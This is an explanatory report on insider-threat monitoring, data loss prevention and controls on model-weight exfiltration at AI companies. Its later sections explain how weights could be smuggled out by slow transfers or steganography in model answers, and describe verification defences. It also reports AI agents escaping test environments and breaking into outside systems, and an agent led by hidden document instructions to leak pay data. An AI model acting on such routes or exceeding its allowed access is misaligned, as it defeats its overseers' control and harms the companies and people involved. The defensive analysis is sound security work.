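# Employee activity monitoring, behavioral analytics and data loss prevention at AI companies

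## What monitoring at an AI company is meant to catch

Companies monitor employees for security by recording and analyzing what they do on company systems, to find people who are taking things they have no right to take. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, these are chiefly the trained models, the source code behind them and unpublished research. The companies log activity, limit what data can leave, score unusual behavior and increasingly use language models to read the results. People on a security team then decide what an unusual entry means.

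Employee monitoring became urgent in 2025 and 2026, as AI companies began to plan for insiders who work for foreign governments. Drawing on a Financial Times report, Constantin (2026) writes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI put an FBI veteran in charge of corporate security in August 2025 and has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic recruited from US intelligence agencies for roles that watch its own staff. In the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the FBI's director ranked the protection of American "super intelligence" work among the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

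### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. This covers employees, contractors, vendors, repair workers with badges and former staff. Because it includes people who have done nothing wrong, a narrower definition is more useful for monitoring, in which an insider is a person with legitimate access (employee, contractor or executive) who misuses it, or whose account someone else misuses. This definition includes misused accounts because monitoring software records account activity, and a stranger with a stolen password can leave the same log entries as the account's owner.

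Misuse is not always malicious. CISA distinguishes negligent people, who know the rules and ignore them, from people who make mistakes, such as mistyping an address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. Others act on purpose, for gain or out of a grievance, and some of them collude with an outsider. Any of these people can send a confidential file to an outside address, and a record of the transfer does not show their intent.

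Some insiders intend theft before they are hired. Constantin quotes a filing with the US securities regulator in which Anthropic says it has been, and expects to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". Anthropic also warns in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join, so checks at hiring are not enough. Remote work makes both problems harder. CISA's revised guide for insider threat programs now covers how remote and hybrid work change an organization's control over physical and digital access, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

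### Weights, source code and ideas

Exfiltration is the technical word for taking data out. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry that uses the wording of the US standards institute NIST, defines it as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". For an AI company, the better test is whether data has left the company's control without permission, since an engineer can leave with an idea without transferring anything from a system. How hard exfiltration is to stop depends a great deal on what the insider wants.

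**Model weights** are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. According to the research organization RAND (2024), training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a stolen model of that kind would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure fixed before training starts, but might infer it from the weights. The defender's one real advantage is the size of the weights, which run to terabytes for leading models. RAND expected that size to make copying easier to monitor or prevent. If a company let no more than ten gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold the weights, a one-terabyte file would take a hundred days to get out, giving the company that long to notice.

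The same limit does almost nothing to protect **source code**, the programs that train and run the models. Code consists of many small files, and engineers need copies on their own machines to do their work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the work on weights to research secrets, says a custom training system can need tens of thousands of lines of code. Fifty thousand lines at forty characters each come to about two megabytes, so someone could copy the whole system out five thousand times a day within a ten-gigabyte allowance. Companies can better protect code with software that recognizes a file's content, whatever its size, and checks where the file is going. OpenAI alleged in 2026 that a former employee had sent out confidential files, though these were hardware documents rather than code. Tech Times UK's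 *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026) reports OpenAI's allegation that the employee transferred the files, which described an unreleased device, before returning to Apple. Apple denies the allegation and says its own review found no supporting evidence.

Content recognition, in turn, fails against **research ideas**, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. These are the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some fit into a few sentences, so they can leak without anyone sending a file. Experts at the group's workshop said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked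 through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. In the case that the Department of Justice announced, an OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recorder in an executive conference room to collect speech.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an idea's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their experts worried most about human methods such as bribery, extortion and drawing people out in conversation. These findings reflect the judgment of 20 specialists, gathered around a workshop in May 2025, rather than a count of thefts. They are consistent with the fact that smaller secrets give technical controls less to measure.

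The three assets overlap. A training method may exist as code on a laptop, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, and stolen weights can reveal part of the method that produced them. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. A stolen idea is of little use to anyone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but a well-equipped competitor or government can use it in every model it trains afterwards. A company that secures its weights but keeps its training methods in a widely shared folder therefore leaves the means of building its future models exposed.

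### Four families of tools and one ordinary day

Monitoring starts with activity logging, called user activity monitoring in its fuller forms. It means recording what a person does on company systems, from logins and file access up to keystrokes and screen captures. NIST's *user activity monitoring* glossary entry gives the official US definition, which is broad: the ability to observe and record an individual's actions "at any time, on any device" that accesses US government information. *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, a bulletin from the US government's National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), lists five capabilities that federal agencies must have at a minimum: recording keystrokes, capturing screens, collecting the full content of applications such as email and chat, following a file after someone renames or moves it, and tying all of this to a specific user. CNSSD 504 is a directive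 for government agencies, so an AI company can record only logins and file access, or monitor nearly as much as the agencies do.

Egress control limits what data may leave a network or machine, by which route and how fast. The ten-gigabyte allowance is an example, and it works without anyone knowing what the data is, whereas data loss prevention (DLP) depends on knowing. Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*, crediting NIST, describes DLP as the methods an organization uses to spot and stop people using or sending sensitive data without permission. In practice, DLP software compares what someone sends, copies or uploads with a set of rules (a project's code name, say, or a digital fingerprint of a known document) and then records the event, warns the person or blocks the transfer.

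Behavioral analytics software scores logged activity by how far it departs from what is normal for the person, their peers, or the file or server involved. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, in the copy at csf.tools' *DE.CM-03*, gives such software as an example of how to find anomalous user activity and so reduce insider threats. The software has no direct way to determine whether unusual activity is harmful.

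The newest family of methods is language-model review, which uses a model to summarize or assess log entries, documents or messages for an analyst. Its advantage over statistical scoring, which uses counts and times, is that it can use plain text, such as a chat message in which someone explains what they are doing.

Dorota, a hypothetical engineer, works on training code and has no bad intentions. Her company runs all four kinds of tool, which might record the following on a Tuesday.

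| What Dorota does | Activity log | Egress control and DLP | Behavioral analytics | Language-model review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:50, logs in from home | Account, laptop, time, network address | Nothing | Usual hour and place for her | Nothing |
| 9:30, copies 3,000 code files to her work laptop | Each file and the time | Nothing, since the laptop belongs to the company | High for her, normal for her team before a release | A note that the copy fits her current task |
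| 11:00, starts a test that loads model weights on company servers | Her account's access to the weights | A few kilobytes of results leaving the servers | Normal for her role | Nothing |
| 15:10, emails slides to her personal address | Message, attachment, recipient | A match on a project's code name, and a block | A higher score: her first message to that address in a year | A summary that cites her chat message about rehearsing on the train, with a low priority |
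| 19:30, explains a training trick to a friend from another company over dinner | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

These events make up one user-day, everything one person did on one day, which many systems score as a unit. The security team received one alert, at 15:10, about a woman who wanted to practice a talk. Most alerts will be false alarms like this one in any company where thieves are rare. The row for dinner is empty, although dinner was the only time the company may have lost something.

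The two right-hand columns depend on the others, because behavioral analytics can score only what another tool recorded, and a language model can read only what the company kept. If Dorota's company had not stored chat messages, the reviewing model would have found no innocent explanation, and her blocked email would have looked worse. A real thief's day could have looked the same up to 15:10, and the thief could also have sent a friend a message about rehearsing.

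### Security monitoring and productivity monitoring

Many employers monitor staff to see how much work they do. This productivity monitoring counts active minutes, keystrokes or finished tasks, and managers may use the results in decisions about pay or dismissal. Security monitoring looks for loss or misuse, and its results go, or should go, to a small team that isn't concerned with productivity. NITTF describes the purpose of the government's monitoring in security terms, as detecting insider threats and supporting authorized investigations.

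Security monitoring and productivity monitoring can use the same tools. The government's list of tools for catching spies includes keystroke records and screen captures, and a manager could use either to catch someone idling. The two practices differ in who may look at the data, for what purpose and with what consequences, and staff usually have to take the employer's word for all of that. A company can move from security monitoring to productivity monitoring without installing anything, by letting managers consult software it bought for security.

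The distinction also matters when interpreting research on how staff react to being watched. Much of that research concerns productivity monitoring, and it is unclear how far the findings apply to security monitoring. Systems that measure output affect everyone all day, whereas staff don't notice most security monitoring until it blocks something. But staff might well mind being suspected of theft after a security alert more than being thought slow because of a poor productivity score, even if few of them are ever suspected.

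### Preventing, detecting and deterring

The 2011 executive order that set up the federal insider threat task force called for programs for "deterring, detecting, and mitigating insider threats", as quoted by DTEX Systems, which sells monitoring software. It helps to judge a tool separately on prevention, detection and deterrence, because it can be good at one and useless for the others.

Prevention makes an act fail. A cap on outgoing data does this even if nobody is watching and the insider doesn't know about it. Detection is how the company learns that something has happened or is under way. It can come from a silent log that blocks nothing, or from a canary, which is a planted file or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. Deterrence discourages people from trying. It depends on what staff believe about the monitoring, so a widely advertised system that works badly may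 deter more people than an excellent one kept secret. The secret system, however, has a better chance of catching someone who would have avoided it had they known about it. Deterrence does nothing about accidents, and probably little about a person whose family a foreign government is threatening.

How useful detection is depends on how early it happens and what is being taken. If a thief needs a hundred days to transfer a model's weights, an alert on the third day saves nearly everything, but an alert after the last day saves very little because the thief can already run the model and copy the file. If documents are taken, a late discovery can at least support a claim against the person who took them. An idea shared over dinner may never trigger an alert, so the company must rely on limiting who knows it and on those people being willing to keep it secret.

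The three effects also differ in how well a company can measure them. It can test blocking by attempting a forbidden upload, and detection by staging thefts and counting how many its analysts notice. Deterrence is harder to measure because an engineer who considers copying a file and decides against it leaves no record in the logs. A year with no detected thefts could reflect successful deterrence, honest staff or thefts that nobody found.

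## Choosing what to record and protecting the records

A company can search for a theft only in the records it has kept, and it has to choose what to record before it knows which theft it will be looking for. Recording everything would avoid this choice, but screen captures and stored chats contain the research the company wants to protect, so a complete archive of staff activity would itself be a target for theft.

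### What each source can show

Identity and login records come from the service that checks passwords and security keys, and show which account signed in, when, and from which device and network address. Almost every other log names an account, so investigators use login records to connect the other logs. Login records do not show who was at the keyboard. If an engineer leaves her laptop unlocked in a café, a stranger could be using her account.

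File storage and code repositories (shared stores of programs and their past versions) log who read, copied or downloaded what. For model weights, this is probably the most useful log, because few people have a reason to copy the files. However, automated jobs read weights all day to run and test models, and an insider who alters one of those jobs can hide a copy among thousands of legitimate reads. For code, the log can show that an employee copied 3,000 files to her laptop, but not what she did with them there.

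The command log of a training cluster, the servers on which a company trains its models, shows who started a job and with which settings. But a log entry with a script's name reveals little unless the company also kept the version of the script that ran. Database logs contain the text of each query and often the number of rows it returned, which helps reveal when someone retrieves the settings of every past training run at once. However, many internal websites query a database through a single shared account, so the log records the website's name instead of the employee's.

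An endpoint agent, a monitoring program on a laptop or phone, can record USB drive use, file renaming, browser uploads and offline work, much of which never reaches a server log. It covers only machines the company manages, and it cannot detect someone photographing the screen. Network flow records also cover unmanaged machines that use the company's network, but they contain only the source and destination addresses, the time and the number of bytes. A 40-gigabyte transfer to an unfamiliar server stands out in these records even when encryption hides the contents, but a small upload to an employee's personal cloud storage doesn't, especially if the company uses the same provider and company and personal traffic go to the same addresses.

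A badge log records that a card opened a door, and a camera can show who carried the card and who followed them in. These sources are the most likely to have helped with the recorder allegedly hidden in an OpenAI conference room, but they are useless for monitoring people who work from home.

Chat and email sometimes contain an explanation for an employee's activity, or an arrangement with an outsider, although anyone planning a theft can discuss it on a private phone. Prompts typed into internal AI tools are a newer source and, like a search history, show what someone wanted to know. These tools can also make file logs less complete. When an employee asks an internal assistant how another team's training method works, the assistant may read twenty documents and reply in two paragraphs. If it reads them through its own account, the file log doesn't link the employee to those documents. The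 company has to store the prompt, the answer and the list of documents together to preserve that link.

### Narrow recording and full capture

The narrowest approach is to log access to sensitive assets (the model weights, the main repositories and some research folders) and little else. This keeps the logs small and leaves most of an employee's day unrecorded. But the company must know where its secrets are, and they can quickly spread to places it doesn't log, such as when someone pastes a research idea into a slide deck.

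The US government's rules for its own systems are at the upper end of how much to record. CNSSD 504, the 2014 directive with the broad definition of user activity monitoring quoted earlier, applies to national security systems. NITTF describes user activity monitoring as continuous, device-level collection across a whole organization to gather "detailed and substantive content about behavioral activity". Agencies should also feed the data into a system that can identify anomalous behavior.

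Federal News Network's *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks* explains that Executive Order 13587 of 2011 and a 2014 Defense Department directive require monitoring on classified networks, but that no such directives exist for unclassified government networks. The requirements also don't cover an AI company's own unclassified network, though they do apply to an employee's activity on a classified network.

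The White House's announcements of September 29, 2026 did not create a duty either. The executive order signed that day concerns terminology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" becomes the government's preferred term in official documents. The accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the same day is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. As reported there, none of the four layers concerns monitoring employees.

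An earlier White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), does mention insider risk. It sets out a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models, subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, among others. The requirements apply to that access, and companies still decide how closely to monitor their own staff, within employment and privacy law.

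Monitoring vendors sell a compromise between these two extremes. DTEX's *Proactive Insider Risk Management for the Public Sector* (2024) describes a product that collects metadata (which programs, files and windows someone used, without their contents) from everyone, and records screens and keystrokes only once the security team has put a person under "focused observation". This seems a sensible default for an AI company because it spares most staff the most intrusive recording, which helps maintain trust and reduces storage. But full capture starts only after someone comes under suspicion, so it can't show what a thief read on screen before then.

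### Making a log usable as evidence

If an alert leads to an accusation and the accused person disputes it, whether the log can settle the dispute depends on what the company decided long before about what to record and how to protect the records.

Each account should belong to one person. If six engineers share the password of an administrative account, a log entry can't show which of them acted. Where work requires a shared account, the company can make people sign in as themselves first and record who took control of the account and when.

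Clocks need to be accurate because an investigation usually combines several logs. Suppose the badge system shows Dorota leaving the building at 18:02, and a file server shows her office desktop copying a restricted folder at 18:05. Someone else appears to have used her machine. But if the server's clock runs six minutes fast, the copy happened at 17:59, while she was still there, and the timing no longer suggests an intruder. Synchronizing every machine to a common time source and recording the time zone prevent such errors, though companies with offices on two continents still get time zones wrong.

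Employees must also be unable to alter or delete the records of their own activity. The usual method is to send each log entry, within seconds, from the machine that produced it to separate write-once storage, where nobody can change or delete it before a set date. A company can also add to each entry a short code computed from the one before, forming a chain in which removing or editing an entry breaks every later link. Neither measure helps if someone falsifies an entry before it leaves the machine, which an administrator may be able to do.

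How long to keep the logs depends on how slowly an insider might steal data. An insider who sends out one gigabyte a day, to stay well below the ten-gigabyte limit described earlier, needs a thousand days to take a one-terabyte model. If the company deletes its logs after 90 days, it never has records of more than 9 percent of that theft at once, and each day's transfer looks trivial. Agencies under CNSSD 504 must retain monitoring data for at least five years, according to DTEX's *CNSSD 504 Requirements Mapping*. That would cover the whole theft with more than two years to spare.

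Instead of keeping five years of detail, a company could delete the details after a year and keep only a daily total of bytes for each person and destination. With 5,000 staff, 50 destinations each and 100 bytes per total, this would take 25 megabytes a day, or about 46 gigabytes over five years, which would fit on a cheap memory card. The totals would still show that the thousand small transfers added up to a terabyte.

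Finally, a log that has stopped recording looks much like one from a quiet day. Someone may have switched off the endpoint agent, or a software update may have broken it. The company can have each source send a signal every few minutes even when there is no activity to report, number the entries so that gaps show, and raise an alert when a busy source drops far below its normal volume. Most such alerts will turn out to be faults, but they are worth investigating because a fault can lose as much evidence as sabotage.

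### When an AI agent acts under an employee's name

The rule of one person per account stops working when staff hand work to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as file storage and chat. The agent often uses the employee's own credentials. If a log entry shows that Dorota's account read a file, she may have read it herself, her agent may have read it for a task she set, or the agent may have done something she never asked for.

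Mishra and Sharad (2026) proved in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that better analysis of ordinary logs can't always determine which task authorized an agent's action. In their example, one agent works on two tasks at once, and the log shows six actions across a file store, a chat service and an internal wiki. One can assign the actions to the two tasks by following the chains of linked calls, or by putting all the file-store actions in one task and the rest in the other. Both assignments fit the log because no entry has a field for the task that authorized the action. The proof is almost a truism, and it doesn't apply to a day when Dorota set only one task. But the ambiguity is common when agents work in parallel, retry failed steps and start other agents.

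Mishra and Sharad's remedy is a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. When an employee sets a task, the gateway issues an identifier tied to that person's verified account and the time. It attaches the identifier to every later tool call, including calls by other agents that the first one starts. It also translates each tool's operations into a few common verbs, such as read, write and share. If an action arrives without an identifier, the gateway labels it "unknown" so that analysts don't mistake missing data for an action that no one delegated.

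Mishra and Sharad compared the gateway with conventional ways of grouping log entries, in a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. In one workflow, the most cautious conventional method recovered a median of 6 percent of a task's actions. Two others recovered the full task at the median but mixed in many other actions, with ambiguity scores of 169 and 1,543, where 1 means no mixing. The gateway scored 1, which Mishra and Sharad acknowledge is true by construction. The score applies only to actions that pass through the gateway, which were about 80 percent of actions in the simulation. To get the benefit, a company has to block routes that bypass the gateway.

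Logging needs particular care when agents pass tasks to one another. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent passes a task to a second, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log names the second agent but not the first or whoever started it. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would therefore require every entry to identify who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, the tool used, the authority for the action, and the rules that applied. It warns against having a coordinating agent only summarize what its helpers did, because the summary omits these details.

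Few organizations seem close to this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 28 percent could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The other 72 percent presumably include some that can do it in most environments, so the figure is a limited guide to the typical deployment.

Credentials can also leak between users. In the test in *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), agents share a memory containing the logins of 99 simulated users, so an agent searching for useful notes for one user can find another user's password. If the agent uses that password and the log records only accounts, its actions will be attributed to the wrong employee.

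Even perfect attribution doesn't show what the user intended. Mishra and Sharad describe a case in which a user asks an agent for a summary of quarterly sales, and the agent reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a broad chat channel. Their gateway would attribute all of this to the user's task, and it would do the same if hidden instructions in a document had misled the agent. The gateway doesn't store prompts, so an analyst also needs the prompt log to see what the employee asked for.

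An AI agent can itself be an insider risk. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without authorization after reaching the internet from test environments. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that most US insider-risk rules define an insider as a person, so they don't cover a model with authorized access. They want the government to monitor such models continuously, as it does cleared staff. For a company's logs, the practical step is to give each agent its own account, linked to the employee who set the task, instead of letting it use the employee's account.

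### One day's logs at a company of 5,000

The table below estimates what a fictional AI company with 5,000 staff would collect in a day if it recorded everything. The endpoint figure uses DTEX's claim of 5 megabytes of metadata per user per day. The agent figure falls within the range that Mishra and Sharad used as a stress test, which comes to 2 to 500 gigabytes when scaled to 5,000 people at one kilobyte per action. The other inputs are illustrative assumptions, and a real company's could easily be several times higher or lower.

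| Source | Assumption | Gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and permissions | 200 entries per person, 1 KB each | 1 |
| Files and repositories | 2,000 entries per person, 1 KB each | 10 |
| Database queries | 2 million, 1 KB each | 2 |
| Cluster commands | 5 million, 1 KB each | 5 |
| Endpoint metadata | 5 MB per person | 25 |
| Network flows, offices and outbound | 100 million, 200 bytes each | 20 |
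| Network flows between training servers | 5 billion, 200 bytes each | 1,000 |
| Badge readers | 20 entries per person, 100 bytes each | 0.01 |
| Cameras | 200, at 2 megabits a second | 4,320 |
| Chat and email, without attachments | 200 messages per person, 5 KB each | 5 |
| Prompts and answers | 100 per person, 20 KB each | 10 |
| AI agents' actions | 50 tasks per person, 200 actions each, 1 KB per action | 50 |
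| Keystrokes | 20,000 per person, 50 bytes each | 5 |
| Screen captures | One every 10 seconds for 8 hours, 200 KB each | 2,880 |

The records total about 8.3 terabytes a day, and 98 percent of that comes from cameras, screen captures and traffic between training servers, so those are the places to cut. Routine screen capture can be the first cut, since the company can still switch it on for a person under investigation. Traffic between training servers is so heavy that a stolen model moving from one to another would probably go unnoticed. Keeping only hourly totals for each of a million pairs of servers would take about 5 gigabytes a day instead of 1,000. Traffic leaving the cluster matters much more and is counted in a different row of the table. Camera footage is worth keeping for perhaps 30 days, and longer for the doors of sensitive rooms.

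Storage is a poor reason to drop anything else. Keystrokes take up only 5 gigabytes, but the company should drop them too, because they include passwords and private messages and the endpoint agent already records most of what an investigator would want from them. The remaining records, apart from the cameras, take up about 133 gigabytes a day, or some 240 terabytes over five years. Chat, email and prompts account for 15 of those gigabytes. They reveal the most about staff and are the likeliest to contain research ideas in plain words, so a company might reasonably delete them sooner than its file logs, even though that saves almost nothing.

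## Controlling how model weights can leave

Logs are most useful against slow thefts, and a daily limit on outgoing data slows the theft of anything as large as model weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight. Stealing it would take 10 days at a limit of 100 gigabytes a day and 1,000 days at a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model.

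OpenAI points out that model weights must be online and decrypted before anyone can use them, whether to answer customers or to develop the next model. The company therefore has to keep them on working computers and control the ways out. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that besides the large size of the weights, the defender benefits from the predictability of servers running a model, which mainly multiply matrices and send text. The thief's main advantage is that customers expect answers to an enormous number of requests a day.

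### From storage to alarm

Limiting what leaves a data center does not protect a copy of the weights on a laptop, so the controls begin with where weights may be stored. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk on data centers and model weights, said that some researchers' laptops still held weights, though companies would probably scale this back. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, so the company also has to guard the server rooms and block removable storage. Few people should have access to the weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

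Data should leave the servers that hold the weights only through a few gateways that count and log everything sent out. Limiting how much each server can send is not enough. Rinberg and colleagues describe a fast theft in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which would hardly stand out on any of them. The company has to measure the total across all servers, which is much easier at three gateways than at 10,000 servers.

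The safest rule at each gateway is to refuse every connection except those to a list of approved destinations, a policy known as deny by default. Blocking only a list of forbidden destinations fails if a thief uses a newly rented server, which won't be on the list. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes using deny by default for the company's research environment. The company keeps its approved list short by reaching cloud services over private links instead of the internet where it can. The list still needs regular review, because a thief could send weights out through an approved site that accepts uploads from anyone.

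A cap on outgoing volume limits the damage if someone misuses an approved connection. It works even on encrypted files, which content inspection can't read. Research clusters take in far more data than they send out, so a company can set a tight cap on outgoing traffic without slowing what comes in. But the cap has to be higher than legitimate traffic on a busy day, and a thief can use whatever capacity is left. If ordinary traffic is 60 gigabytes a day and the cap is 100, a thief who uses the remaining 40 would need 25 days to take out a terabyte.

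Finally, the company can set an alarm on the total amount of data that leaves over weeks and months. Suppose it goes off once 50 gigabytes that nobody can match to a known job have left. A thief taking 1 gigabyte a day would trigger it on day 50, after copying 5 percent of the weights. The count has to cover all accounts, machines and destinations, which a company can do by adding up the daily totals described earlier. Ordinary traffic with no recorded explanation also counts, so half a gigabyte of it a day would set off the alarm every 100 days without any theft, and analysts may learn to ignore the alarm.

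All of these controls depend on someone reacting in time. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can intervene, leaks that last days or weeks, and leaks so slow that the stolen model may be worthless by the end. A cap can turn a fast leak into one that lasts weeks, but someone still has to notice it. An administrator who can change the gateway's rules could raise the cap, so those changes also need a second approver.

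### What shrinks the margin

The number of days a thief needs to transfer a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, divided by the daily cap on outbound data. A thief can't change the cap without help, but may accept a smaller file.

| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size | Time at 100 GB a day | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 | 2 TB | 20 days | 2,000 days |
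| 1 trillion | 1 | 1 TB | 10 days | 1,000 days |
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 500 GB | 5 days | 500 days |
| 100 billion | 0.5 | 50 GB | 12 hours | 50 days |
| 30 billion | 0.5 | 15 GB | 3.6 hours | 15 days |

Storing each parameter with less precision can shrink the file by half or more. This usually makes the model somewhat worse, but a thief might accept that. Ordinary file compression probably saves much less, and Rinberg and colleagues treat weights as incompressible in their proofs. A company should therefore base its cap on the smallest version of the model that would be worth stealing, which may be a quarter the size of the file on its servers.

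Smaller models are harder to protect with a cap. A limit of 100 gigabytes a day would seriously hinder the theft of a trillion-parameter model, but a company would have less than an afternoon to notice the theft of a 30-billion-parameter one. Smaller models are usually less valuable, so some companies might reasonably leave them under the looser cap.

Legitimate bulk transfers can remove the margin. A company that serves its model from a cloud partner's data centers has to send the partner a full copy. At 100 gigabytes a day, that would take ten days, so the company will want to make an exception, and a thief who can use the exception faces no cap. It seems best to give such transfers their own route, with a fixed destination, an expected file size and two approvers, instead of raising the general cap for a day. The partner's data centers then need the same controls, since they hold the same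 weights.

Exceptions are common. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that they are sometimes vital for research and that it adds compensating controls when it grants them. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. It called the limits preliminary and gave no figure. Anthropic expected to lower them over time until even an attacker who had broken into its systems would find it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed. It said that setting the limits had forced it to learn how data flows out of those systems, which helped its security team detect other problems. It also said that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with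 no outside connection.

The standard's scope excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's underlying policy excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. It also excludes insiders working for a state, and covers only "basic" insider risk from people without such access. Some of the controls, especially two-person approval, still apply to the excluded insiders, but in May 2025 Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop them and listed better defenses against sophisticated insiders as future work.

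OpenAI's documents say more about connections than about volume. In its 2024 post, OpenAI describes the approved list and says several people must approve access to storage holding weights, but withholds details of how it detects theft. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires network segmentation and isolated workloads for models that reach the "High" capability threshold, but does not mention a volume cap. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "restricted egress by default" under insider threats, alongside staff screening and monitoring for anomalous activity.

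OpenAI tightened these controls after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports new network isolation, designed so that breaking into one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet. In its research clusters, OpenAI also paused model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. So some research work could still reach the internet, presumably through approved routes, two years after OpenAI described its deny-by-default policy. The incident involved AI agents, but an employee trying to steal model weights would have to get past the same network controls.

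OpenAI reported that these changes came at great cost and delayed research. A significant number of workloads were still on hold on August 18, and OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run ten days later. Delays like these are a good reason to doubt that companies will adopt very tight caps before an incident forces them to.

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably stop, which gives a common scale for comparing companies. In Rinberg and colleagues' summary, level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops most professional attackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort. Level 3 adds cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 stops most standard operations by the most capable cyber institutions, and level 5 stops most of their top-priority operations. Anthropic's ASL-3 has a similar name but belongs to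 a different scale, and it requires less protection against insiders than RAND's level 3 does.

No company publishes its level. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching level 5, estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI companies were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, that a few might have begun work on level 4, and that some were much lower. This was an informal impression, and it predates the changes OpenAI made in 2026. If it was right, many companies could not yet count on stopping an insider. Thiergart also asked whether a company at level 5 could serve customers at all.

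### The exit that has to stay open

A company can't cap its model's answers at 1 gigabyte a day. At about four bytes per token, a company that produces a trillion tokens a day sends its customers 4 terabytes of text, four times the size of a one-terabyte model. Someone who controls the servers that generate the answers, such as an insider who can change the servers' software, could send the weights out encoded in the text.

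Sending the weights openly would produce pages of gibberish, which a simple filter can catch. A more careful thief could hide the data in answers that read normally, a practice called steganography. For each token, a language model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the software then picks one at random. Several candidates are often suitable, so a thief can encode data by choosing among them deliberately instead. Filters that look for strange strings or surprising wording will miss much of the data hidden this way.

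Rinberg and colleagues' defense relies on the software deriving each random choice of token from a starting number called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the customer's request and the seed can work out which token an uncompromised server should have chosen. In their design, the company logs every request, answer and seed. A separate verification server, running a trusted copy of the model, recomputes a random sample of the answers, and the security team investigates significant differences.

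Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this makes checking three to five times as fast for short texts, and that the gap grows with longer ones. The company also needs to check only a small sample. A terabyte of text a day, sent in 2-kilobyte messages, is 500 million messages. If 1 percent of them carried stolen data, a sample of one message in 5,000 would include about 1,000 of those every day.

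Even an uncompromised server doesn't always produce the expected token, because chips round numbers as they calculate and the order of the calculations changes with how busy the server is. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 2 percent of tokens were uncertain in this way. The verification server therefore estimates how likely an uncompromised server would have been to produce each token with that seed, and accepts the token if that likelihood is above a threshold.

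This also limits how much a thief can send without producing a token that the check rejects. The number of hidden bits a position can carry is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the check accepts there, which is zero bits for one token, one bit for two and three bits for eight. If 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, a thief can send at most about 0.02 bits per token on average. Rinberg and colleagues use this simplified picture for one of their proofs, which also assumes that the recipient doesn't know the seed. They warn that a thief might find requests that produce more positions with more than one acceptable token.

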